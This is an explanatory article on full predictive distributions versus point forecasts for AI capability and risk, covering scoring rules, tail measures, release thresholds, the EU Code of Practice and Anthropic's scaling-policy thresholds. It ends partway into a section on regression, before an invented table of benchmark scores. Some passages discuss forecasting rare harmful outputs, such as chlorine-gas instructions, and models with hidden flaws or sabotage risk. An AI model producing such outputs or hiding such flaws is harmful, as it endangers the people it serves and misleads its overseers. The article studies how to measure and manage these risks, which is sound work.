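# Full predictive distributions and point forecasts of AI capability and risk

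## What is a full predictive distribution?

A predictive distribution is a forecast that assigns a probability to every value an unknown quantity could take. A point forecast gives a single value, usually a mean or a median. For tomorrow's high temperature, a point forecast might be 21 degrees, while a predictive distribution might give a probability for each temperature between 10 and 30 degrees. Meteorologists began developing ways to evaluate such distributions around 1950. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, list later uses that include the United Nations' population forecasts and the Bank of England's inflation projections. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) argue in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that machine-learning predictions should also be distributions, because these give users more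 information and help them make better decisions under uncertainty.

Forecasts about AI systems involve the same choice. A developer who wants to know how well the next model will write code, or how often it will give dangerous advice, can ask for one number or the full distribution.

### Outcomes and conditions

The most familiar thing to forecast about an AI system is its benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks it gets right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses results on software tasks to estimate a system's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system succeeds half the time.

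In safety forecasts, the predicted quantity is more often a failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. If a model refuses a query 99 times out of 100, the elicitation probability is about 0.01, and a tester who samples a single answer will probably see nothing wrong.

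A forecast can also be expressed in money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts, some human and some simulated by language models, give ranges for these factors at different levels of AI skill on two hacking benchmarks. The output is a distribution of expected yearly losses in US dollars. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them for now.

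All of these quantities depend on known conditions, which statisticians call covariates. Training compute is an obvious one for benchmark scores. The training seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training, can also matter a great deal. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differ only in their seed and whose scores on an addition task fall into a high cluster and a low one. The wording of the prompt and the number of attempts the system gets at each task are also conditions.

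For failures the number of queries can dominate everything else. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every $p_i$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% in a test of a thousand queries and 63% in a deployment of a million.

Let $x$ be the conditions and $y$ the outcome. The goal is to estimate the conditional density $f(y\mid x)$, which describes how probability is spread over outcomes when the conditions are $x$. *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (Chin, Jou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that, under mild assumptions, the outcome equals $G(U,x)$, where $G$ is a fixed function and $U$ is a random number independent of $x$. For a benchmark score, $x$ might be compute alone,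 and $U$ would then stand for everything else that affected the score. If the forecaster also records the training data, it becomes part of $x$ instead of $U$.

### Density, quantile and tail on ten invented scores

Suppose a developer trains the same model ten times, changing only the seed, and the runs score

31, 33, 34, 35, 37, 37, 40, 44, 52 and 77

percent on some benchmark. Take these ten values, each with probability one tenth, as the predictive distribution for an eleventh run.

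The density is the probability per unit of width around each value. Six of the ten scores fall between 30 and 40, so a histogram with bins ten points wide has a density of 0.6/10 = 0.06 per point there. The density is 0.02 between 40 and 50, 0.01 between 50 and 60, zero between 60 and 70, and 0.01 between 70 and 80. A density must be multiplied by a width to give a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 over the whole range.

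The cumulative distribution function $F(y)$ is the probability that the outcome is at or below $y$. Here $F(40)=0.7$, because seven of the ten runs scored 40 or less. Conversely, the $\alpha$ quantile is the value that the outcome is at or below with probability $\alpha$. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 37. The 0.9 quantile is 52, although 60 or 70 would fit the definition equally well, because no run scored between 52 and 77.

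The exceedance probability of a threshold is the probability of an outcome above it, $1-F$. It is 0.2 for a threshold of 50 and 0.1 for a threshold of 60. The tail is the part of the distribution that holds the rare, extreme values. Here it includes the 77 and perhaps the 52, because the definition doesn't set where a tail begins.

Forecasters often state a few quantiles without specifying the rest of the distribution. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a forecast from January 2026 of the longest METR time horizon at the end of that year: 15 hours at the 0.2 quantile, 24 hours at the median and 40 hours at the 0.8 quantile. By early March, after a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra's guess for the end of the year had risen to over 100 hours. The January forecast gave a 20% probability of exceeding 40 hours, but the three quantiles do not show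 whether 100 hours was unlikely or nearly impossible under that forecast.

### A point forecast is the answer to a chosen loss

If the developer must give a single number for the eleventh run, the best choice depends on the loss, the penalty for forecasting $q$ when $y$ happens. Squared error, $(y-q)^2$, is smallest on average when $q$ is the mean, which is 42 for the invented scores. Absolute error, $|y-q|$, is smallest on average when $q$ is the median, which is 37. The mean is five points higher because squaring makes the run at 77 count for much more.

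For a quantile the matching penalty is the pinball loss:

$$L_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, a forecast one point too low has a loss of 0.9, and a forecast one point too high has a loss of 0.1. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss at rate $\alpha$ if the outcome is above $q$, which has probability $1-F(q)$, and increases it at rate $1-\alpha$ if the outcome is below $q$, which has probability $F(q)$. These effects cancel on average when $F(q)=\alpha$, so the best forecast is the $\alpha$-quantile. At $\alpha=0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is again the median.

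| Average loss over the ten scores | Forecast 37 | Forecast 42 | Forecast 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 194.8 | 169.8 | 269.8 |
| Absolute error | 8.0 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| Pinball loss, α = 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score attainable with a given amount of training compute, not the typical score. They use a high quantile rather than the observed maximum because outliers are common. Their smoothed pinball loss, with $\alpha=0.98$, penalizes a forecast that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. For models whose base training took $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted 0.98 quantile on a set of hard mathematics problems is 54%, which would be badly misleading if read as an expected score.

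The wrong loss function can also make a bad forecaster look good. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean. A statistician who forecast the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the loss function beforehand or specifying which summary they should forecast, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

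AI risk estimates can be just as lopsided. In one ransomware scenario from Murray and colleagues, the mean of the distribution built from human experts' answers lies above its 0.75 quantile. According to that distribution, the true value has less than a one-in-four chance of exceeding the mean, which a reader couldn't tell from the mean alone. A reader who has the whole distribution can work out the mean, the median or any quantile, and doesn't have to guess which one the forecaster meant.

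### Outcome spread and parameter uncertainty

A wide distribution can come from two sources, which call for different remedies. Outcome spread, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true distribution exactly. Parameter uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the distribution itself. According to *JUCAL* (2026), no epistemic uncertainty remains once the true distribution $f(y\mid x)$ is fully known, although several outcomes may still be possible.

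When a language model samples its answers at random, its score varies from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points, so even someone who knew a model's true accuracy exactly could not say what it would score on its next run.

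Parameter uncertainty appears when a test has few questions. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164. If a model answers half of them correctly, its accuracy on the wider population of such questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/164}$, or about 4 points (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Four times as many questions would halve the part of this noise that comes from the choice of questions, so that part is parameter uncertainty, not outcome spread. Wang calls it irreducible, which is accurate only for a fixed test, where repeated runs on the same questions never remove it. METR's time horizons have the same problem, but worse. The 12-hour estimate that prompted Cotra to revise the January forecast came with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the task set behind it had only 19 tasks with estimated human times above eight hours.

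It is easy to report one source of uncertainty and forget the other. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares ways of training a model on a test of 1,000 items. The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, but retraining with the same recipe and a new seed moved the results by roughly twice as much. That error bar is therefore far too narrow as a forecast for the next training run. Murray and colleagues' distributions of dollar losses describe experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss, but don't include the variation between quiet and disastrous years.

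A predictive distribution in the full sense includes both. Tyralis and Papacharalampous give the standard formula, in which $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{data})=\int f(y\mid\theta,x)\;p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta.$$

A full predictive distribution is the average of the outcome distributions for each possible $\theta$, weighted by how plausible each $\theta$ is given the data. Averaging $\theta$ first can give the wrong forecast. Suppose a model fails either on one query in 1,000 or on one in 10,000, with even odds between the two. Over 10,000 independent queries, at least one failure is practically certain at the first rate and has a 63% chance at the second, so the correct forecast is about 82%. A forecaster who first averages the two rates to 0.00055 and treats that as the known rate gets 99.6%.

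More data usually shrinks parameter uncertainty, but only if it is the right kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of deployment data removes the uncertainty, but a single observation from elsewhere does. Similarly, millions of ordinary conversations with a chatbot may not show how it answers a kind of request that its users have never made. Outcome spread is irreducible only while the list of conditions stays fixed, since measuring a new condition can explain some of the spread.

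### Scores, coverage and calibration

One outcome cannot prove a distribution right or wrong, but a forecaster can assign a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome and average the penalties over many pairs. With some penalties, a forecaster can expect a better score by being dishonest. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42, while one who claims the event is certain has an expected penalty of only 0.30. The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance, which lowers the honest forecaster's expected penalty to 0.21 and leaves the other's at 0.30.

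A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $P$ when the truth is $Q$, as in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum.

The log score is $-\log f(y)$, the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. If the eleventh run scores 37, the histogram forecast's log score is $-\ln 0.06\approx2.8$; if the run scores 50, the log score is $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$. If the run scores 65, the log score is infinite, because the histogram assigned no probability to that region. Choosing a model to minimise the log score is the same as fitting it by maximum likelihood, which is the usual way to train mixture density networks, neural networks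 that build $f(y\mid x)$ out of several simple curves.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at or below the threshold $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand is therefore the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether $y\le z$, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. For a forecast that is a sample, Jordan and colleagues give a version that needs no integration. It takes the average distance from the sample's members to the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between members. If the eleventh run scores 50, this formula gives 13.8 − 6.12 = 7.68 points for the ten invented scores.

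For a single-valued forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts can be compared directly with distributions. For the same outcome, the mean, 42, has a CRPS of 8 and the median has a CRPS of 13. When outcomes follow the ten-score distribution, the full forecast averages 6.12 and the best possible point forecast averages 8.0.

Researchers already use such scores on AI data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed time horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The original method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian allowed a curve instead, and the new estimates scored better on held-out data under a set of proper scoring rules.

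Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval. The interval between a forecast's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes. If it contains 37 out of 50, coverage is 74% and the interval is too narrow or in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues report the coverage error for their one-sided limit, which is the observed share of models at or below the fitted quantile minus the intended share. If 96 of 100 newer models were at or below the 0.98 quantile, the error would be 0.96 − 0.98 = −0.02, and models would be exceeding the limit twice as often as they should (4% instead of 2%).

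A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For a continuous outcome $Y$ and a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$, one common version requires $P(F(Y)\le u)=u$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of outcomes fall below their forecast's 0.1 quantile and a fifth below the 0.2 quantile. Intervals between quantiles then have the right coverage (*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, 2021).

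A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Suppose someone ignores compute and issues the same distribution for every model, copied from the record of all past scores. That forecast will be calibrated as long as new models resemble the old ones, but it won't be sharp, meaning it won't concentrate probability on a narrow range. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the standard goal, which is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. It notes that proper scoring rules encourage both qualities, though a good average score can hide a poor forecast of the tail, because few outcomes land there.

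## When does the shape of the distribution change a deployment decision?

A forecast bears on a deployment decision through the cost of each outcome. Let $L(a,y)$ be the loss from taking action $a$, such as releasing a model or holding it back, when the outcome is $y$. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss,

$$E[L(a,Y)]=\int L(a,y)\,f(y\mid x)\,dy.$$

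This integral is taken over the whole density, but with some loss functions everything except the mean cancels out. The shape of the distribution can change a decision only with other loss functions.

### Which number each kind of loss requires

Suppose a company pays customers 200 dollars each time its coding assistant deletes a file by mistake, and will earn $B$ dollars if it releases the assistant. If $Y$ is the number of deletions, the loss from release is $200Y-B$ and the expected loss is $200\,E[Y]-B$. The company should release the assistant if the mean number of deletions is below $B/200$, whatever the shape of the distribution. This rule holds only while the loss is linear in $Y$. If 10,000 deletions would bankrupt the company, the loss isn't linear, and the mean alone is no longer enough to decide whether to release.

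Many safety decisions involve a threshold instead. Suppose that harm worth $H$ occurs if the outcome is above $t$, that no harm occurs otherwise, and that holding the model back costs $C$ in lost revenue and lost benefit to users. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of $H\cdot P(Y>t)$, so the developer should hold back when

$$P(Y>t)\cdot H>C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(Y>t)>\frac{C}{H}.$$

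If the harm would cost $100 million and a delay would cost $1 million, delaying is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. A delay can therefore be right even when the most likely outcome is far below the threshold for harm.

A track record is a poor guide to probabilities this small. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a world with a 2% yearly chance of some large catastrophe. One will occur about every 50 years, and until it does, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2%. There is a slightly better than even chance that no catastrophe occurs for 34 years. If the rule is to release only when the yearly risk is below 1%, the forecaster with the better record would recommend release in each of those years, even though the true risk is twice the cutoff.

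Other decisions set an amount, such as how many flagged conversations a developer's human reviewers can handle in a day. If each conversation beyond that capacity costs $u$ and each unused slot costs $o$, the expected cost is smallest when capacity equals the $u/(u+o)$ quantile of daily demand. This cost function is the pinball loss again, multiplied by a constant. If a missed conversation costs 95 dollars and an unused slot costs 5, the developer should staff for the 0.95 quantile, which demand exceeds on one day in twenty. If demand is symmetric, staffing for the mean would leave too few reviewers on about half of all days.

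A quantile doesn't depend on how far outcomes go beyond it. The 0.8 quantile of the ten invented scores is 44, and it would still be 44 if the best run had scored 97 instead of 77. If the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, that difference could matter more than anything else in the forecast. Expected shortfall at level $\alpha$ is the average outcome in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du,$$

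where $q_u$ is the $u$ quantile and higher outcomes are worse. For the ten scores, $\mathrm{ES}_{0.8}$ is the average of the top two, 64.5. It would rise to 74.5 if the best run had scored 97.

Expected shortfall fits cases where harm begins at a threshold and grows in proportion to the excess. If the threshold is the $\alpha$ quantile, the average excess, counting outcomes below the threshold as zero, is $(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha-q_\alpha)$. For the ten scores and a threshold of 44, that is 0.2 × 20.5 = 4.1 points. A cautious developer can also set a limit on expected shortfall, refusing to release any model whose $\mathrm{ES}_{0.99}$ is above some number of failures, even if the average number is low.

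### Two score forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation

Suppose a developer is about to train a model and wants to forecast its score on a test of hacking skill. One forecast gives equal chances to a score of 35 and a score of 65. Small models that differ only in their training seed have produced two-peaked score distributions like this. Another forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Both forecasts have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15.

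| | 35 or 65 | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of passing 60 | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of passing 70 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.9 quantile | 65 | 69 |
| Expected shortfall, α = 0.9 | 65 | 76 |

Suppose a model above the threshold would cause 10 million dollars of harm. If the threshold is 60 and a delay costs 3 million, the cutoff is 30%. The developer should hold the model back under the two-peaked forecast, where release has an expected harm of 5 million, and release it under the normal forecast, where the expected harm is 2.5 million. If the threshold is 70 and a delay costs half a million, the cutoff is 5%, and the developer should instead release the model under the two-peaked forecast and hold it back under the normal one.

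A developer who only checks whether the mean is below the threshold will release the model in all four cases. Reporting "50, plus or minus 15" doesn't help, because it describes both forecasts equally well.

The shape of the distribution changes the decision when the cutoff $C/H$ lies between the exceedance probabilities of the distributions the developer considers possible. For some thresholds and costs, it makes no difference. At a threshold of 50, both forecasts give an even chance of passing the threshold. At a threshold of 70 and a cutoff of 30%, both lead to release.

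### Two models with ten expected failures

Failure rates can produce a much larger contrast. Suppose one model is known to fail on one query in 100,000. A second model has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it fail on one query in 1,000, and without the flaw it never fails. Over a million queries, the expected number of failures is 10 for each model.

| Over a million queries | Steady model | Possibly flawed model |
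|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 100 failures | below $10^{-60}$ | 1% |
| 0.99 quantile of failures | 18 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, α = 0.99 | 19 | 1,000 |

Which model is safer depends on the harm. If a single failure could cause a disaster, such as by giving someone a usable recipe for a pathogen, the possibly flawed model is about a hundred times less likely to cause it. If the developer can clean up after 100 failures but not after 1,000, the steady model is safe, while the possibly flawed model has a 1% chance of causing more failures than the developer can handle. If every failure costs 200 dollars, the expected cost is 2,000 dollars for both models.

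The 0.99 quantile is the most misleading number in the table. It is zero for a model with a 1% chance of a flaw that causes about 1,000 failures, because that probability is just small enough to fall outside the quantile. The expected shortfall at the same level, which is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes, is about 1,000.

### When the mean failure rate is enough

In the example above, the 1% is doubt about the model, and the same unknown rate applies to every query. The answer changes if the 1% describes the queries instead. Suppose that one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$ and the rest have an elicitation probability of zero. The mean $\mu$ is again $10^{-5}$. If users choose $n$ queries independently from this known population and the model answers each one once, the chance of no failure is

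$$E\Bigl[\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}E[1-p_i]=(1-\mu)^n.$$

For a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%, the same as for the steady model. The first equality holds because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Each $p_i$ then appears only once and to the first power, so only its mean affects the result. To someone who doesn't know the individual $p_i$, each query fails independently with probability $\mu$. The number of failures therefore has a binomial distribution, and even the chance of more than 100 failures depends only on $\mu$ and $n$.

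The argument depends on all three assumptions. If the queries share one unknown failure rate $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ queries is $E[(1-p)^n]$. This is at least $(1-E[p])^n$, because $(1-p)^n$ is convex in $p$. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore lowers the chance of at least one failure but makes very large numbers of failures more likely.

The argument also fails when users repeat queries. Suppose users choose 100 queries and send each one 10,000 times, which again makes a million answers. If every query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, at least one failure is still 99.995% likely. If one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$ and the rest have zero, the chance is only 63%, because 37% of the time none of the 100 chosen queries is dangerous. Attackers often send the same query repeatedly, so a developer worried about misuse can't assume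 that the model will answer each query only once.

In practice, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the distribution of elicitation probabilities is known. Suppose one query in 100,000 always produces the failure and the others never do. The mean is again $10^{-5}$, but a test of a thousand random queries has a 99% chance of missing every dangerous one, and the tester would then estimate the mean as zero. Although the mean is enough to make the decision, estimating it requires knowledge of the tail. This is one reason Jones and colleagues forecast the worst queries of a deployment from a small sample.

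### Is a point forecast of the right quantity enough?

Every rule so far bases the decision on one or two numbers computed from the distribution. A developer who has already fixed $t$, $C$ and $H$ needs only $P(Y>t)$ and could ask for it directly. That probability would also be a point forecast, but of a more useful quantity than the mean score.

This objection is correct for a single decision with a fixed threshold and fixed costs. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* similarly argues that forecasts are more useful when someone commissions them for a particular decision. Much AI forecasting has not been tied to a decision in this way. One of the paper's examples is a tournament question about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. Starting from the decision is good advice, and a developer who follows it will often need only one exceedance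 probability.

A single exceedance probability may not be enough when people with different thresholds use the same forecast. The probability of exceeding 60 works for everyone whose threshold is 60, since each user can compare it with their own ratio $C/H$, but it is little help to a user whose threshold is 70. If that user knows only that the chance of passing 60 is 25%, the chance of passing 70 could be anything from zero to 25%.

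A quantile has the opposite limitation. The condition $P(Y>t)>C/H$ is the same as $t<q_{1-C/H}$, so the 0.95 quantile works for any threshold $t$, but only for a cutoff $C/H$ of 5%. A hospital and a game studio that build products on the same model will probably differ in both threshold and costs, but each can get the number it needs from the full distribution.

A forecaster may also have to work before the threshold is settled, and developers do revise their thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, a threshold for automated research applied once a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic explained that it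 meant the first. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced the 2018–2024 baseline for research speed. Progress now had to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it had observed without such help.

In July, a forecaster who had given only a 10% probability of meeting the February threshold would have had to make a new forecast, while one who had given a distribution for the yearly rate of capability progress could have used it to calculate the probability of exceeding the new threshold. But a distribution helps only if it describes the quantity that ends up in the rule. Even a perfect forecast of researchers' productivity would not have been enough to answer the question as Anthropic clarified it in April.

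### What the EU code and Anthropic's policy require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and these companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the safety and security part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. Both the word "moderate" and a range of percentages combined with a range of damages in euros are acceptable.

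The EU's Code of Practice explicitly allows qualitative risk estimates, so a provider can meet the format requirement by rating a risk "moderate", which leaves no number to compare with $C/H$. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, which describes risk modelling and estimation as a major advance on current practice, overstates the duty when it says the estimate "quantifies" probability and severity.

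The code also requires capability forecasts. Signatories define risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the current model. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. Samwald and colleagues specify that these timelines may be time ranges or probability distributions, and that signatories must justify them and state their assumptions and uncertainties. A regulator learns little from a range such as "2027 to 2029" unless the provider also states the probability that the date falls inside it, which could be 50% or 95%.

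Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get around. The code doesn't prescribe a method for calculating the margin, but a provider can calculate one from a predictive distribution. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 70 and the provider accepts at most a 5% chance of passing it. If the forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 15, the mean can be no higher than about 45, so the margin is 25 points. If the forecast has two equally likely peaks, each 15 points from the mean, the mean can be as high as 55 and the margin is only 15 points.

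If a risk is unacceptable, or a provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the provider must take measures before proceeding, which may include restricting or withdrawing the model. The code does not attach a probability to "reasonably foresee", so two providers with the same forecast could make different decisions and both believe they had complied.

Company policy has moved in the same direction, but with few numbers. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin between the models the company tested and the more capable ones further scaling would produce. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It lacked the techniques to make confident predictions about the buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities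 improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

The rewritten policy of February 2026 introduced regular risk reports, which Anthropic described as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But Anthropic's list of what the reports must contain does not require a probability, an interval or a distribution. It requires an analysis of the absolute risk left after safeguards, an overall risk assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks.

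A decision from the same month shows that a company can act sensibly on a vague forecast if the precaution takes little effort. Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The burden of writing a report is very small compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model, so $C/H$ is tiny and a small exceedance probability justifies the work, whether it is 5% or 20%. Delaying a major release is a far greater burden, so the difference between 5% and 20% could change that decision.

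### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

In November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its safety threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the definition Anthropic set in July, it can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. In the policy's example, effective scale, which combines computing power and better algorithms, grows ninefold a year at the baseline rate. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for 81-fold growth in a year.

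Anthropic's estimates had been close to this line for months. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. With the policy's ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

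A central estimate this close to a threshold is almost useless without its spread. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 and its error is normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 0.1%. If it is 0.3, the chance is 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which puts the chance below one half, but a 4% chance and a 40% chance could call for different precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

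A broader study by METR did not settle the question. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The threshold lies well inside that interval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Cotra read the public version alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

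Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a company to disclose its risks in a prospectus. On November 2 it warned in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus again and said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that a technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, did not classify that model as having met the threshold, though it described the assessment as uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the technical document covers only one model, while the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading.

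A good reason to let expectations count is that much of the evidence, as Zinner explains, consists of lagging indicators. By the time benchmark results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. Better security also takes time to build. If it takes six months, a company needs to forecast the rate of progress six months from now, and if it waits until it observes a doubling, it will be six months late.

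The word "expect" doesn't specify a decision rule, however. Suppose a company gives a 70% probability to a speed-up of 1.5 and a 30% probability to a speed-up of 4. The mean is 2.25, so the company expects more than a doubling in the statistical sense. But the chance of exceeding 2 is only 30%, so in the everyday sense it expects less. Under the threshold rule, the company should act if 30% is greater than $C/H$, whichever reading it uses. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify a probability, so a reader can't tell which of these tests Anthropic applied.

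The burden of acting also depends on which measures the threshold triggers. Anthropic's July plan for the threshold consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports. It does not include a halt to deployment. In the February version, Anthropic promised to delay development or deployment as needed in certain situations that depended on its competitors, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparably capable model. Since most of the planned measures are less burdensome than a halt, a fairly low probability of doubling would be enough to justify them.

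Outsiders can't check whether the probability was high enough. METR listed the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions, and Zinner points out that the list includes forecasts of metrics for future models. Zinner adds that the prospectus doesn't identify those models or give a size or a date for the expected speed-up. Without a date and a stated probability, nobody will be able to score the forecast later either.

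## How do statistical regression methods estimate a whole distribution?

Ordinary regression estimates the mean outcome $y$ under given conditions $x$. Estimating the whole density $f(y\mid x)$ is harder, because a data set rarely has more than a few outcomes under exactly the same conditions. Every method therefore also uses outcomes from other conditions, which requires an assumption about how the distribution changes with $x$.

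A small invented data set shows the differences. Suppose a developer has benchmark scores, in percent, for fifteen models trained with three amounts of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Scores of five models |
|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 18, 20, 21, 23, 26 |
| $10^{23}$ | 24, 27, 30, 34, 42 |
| $10^{24}$ | 30, 34, 39, 45, 58 |

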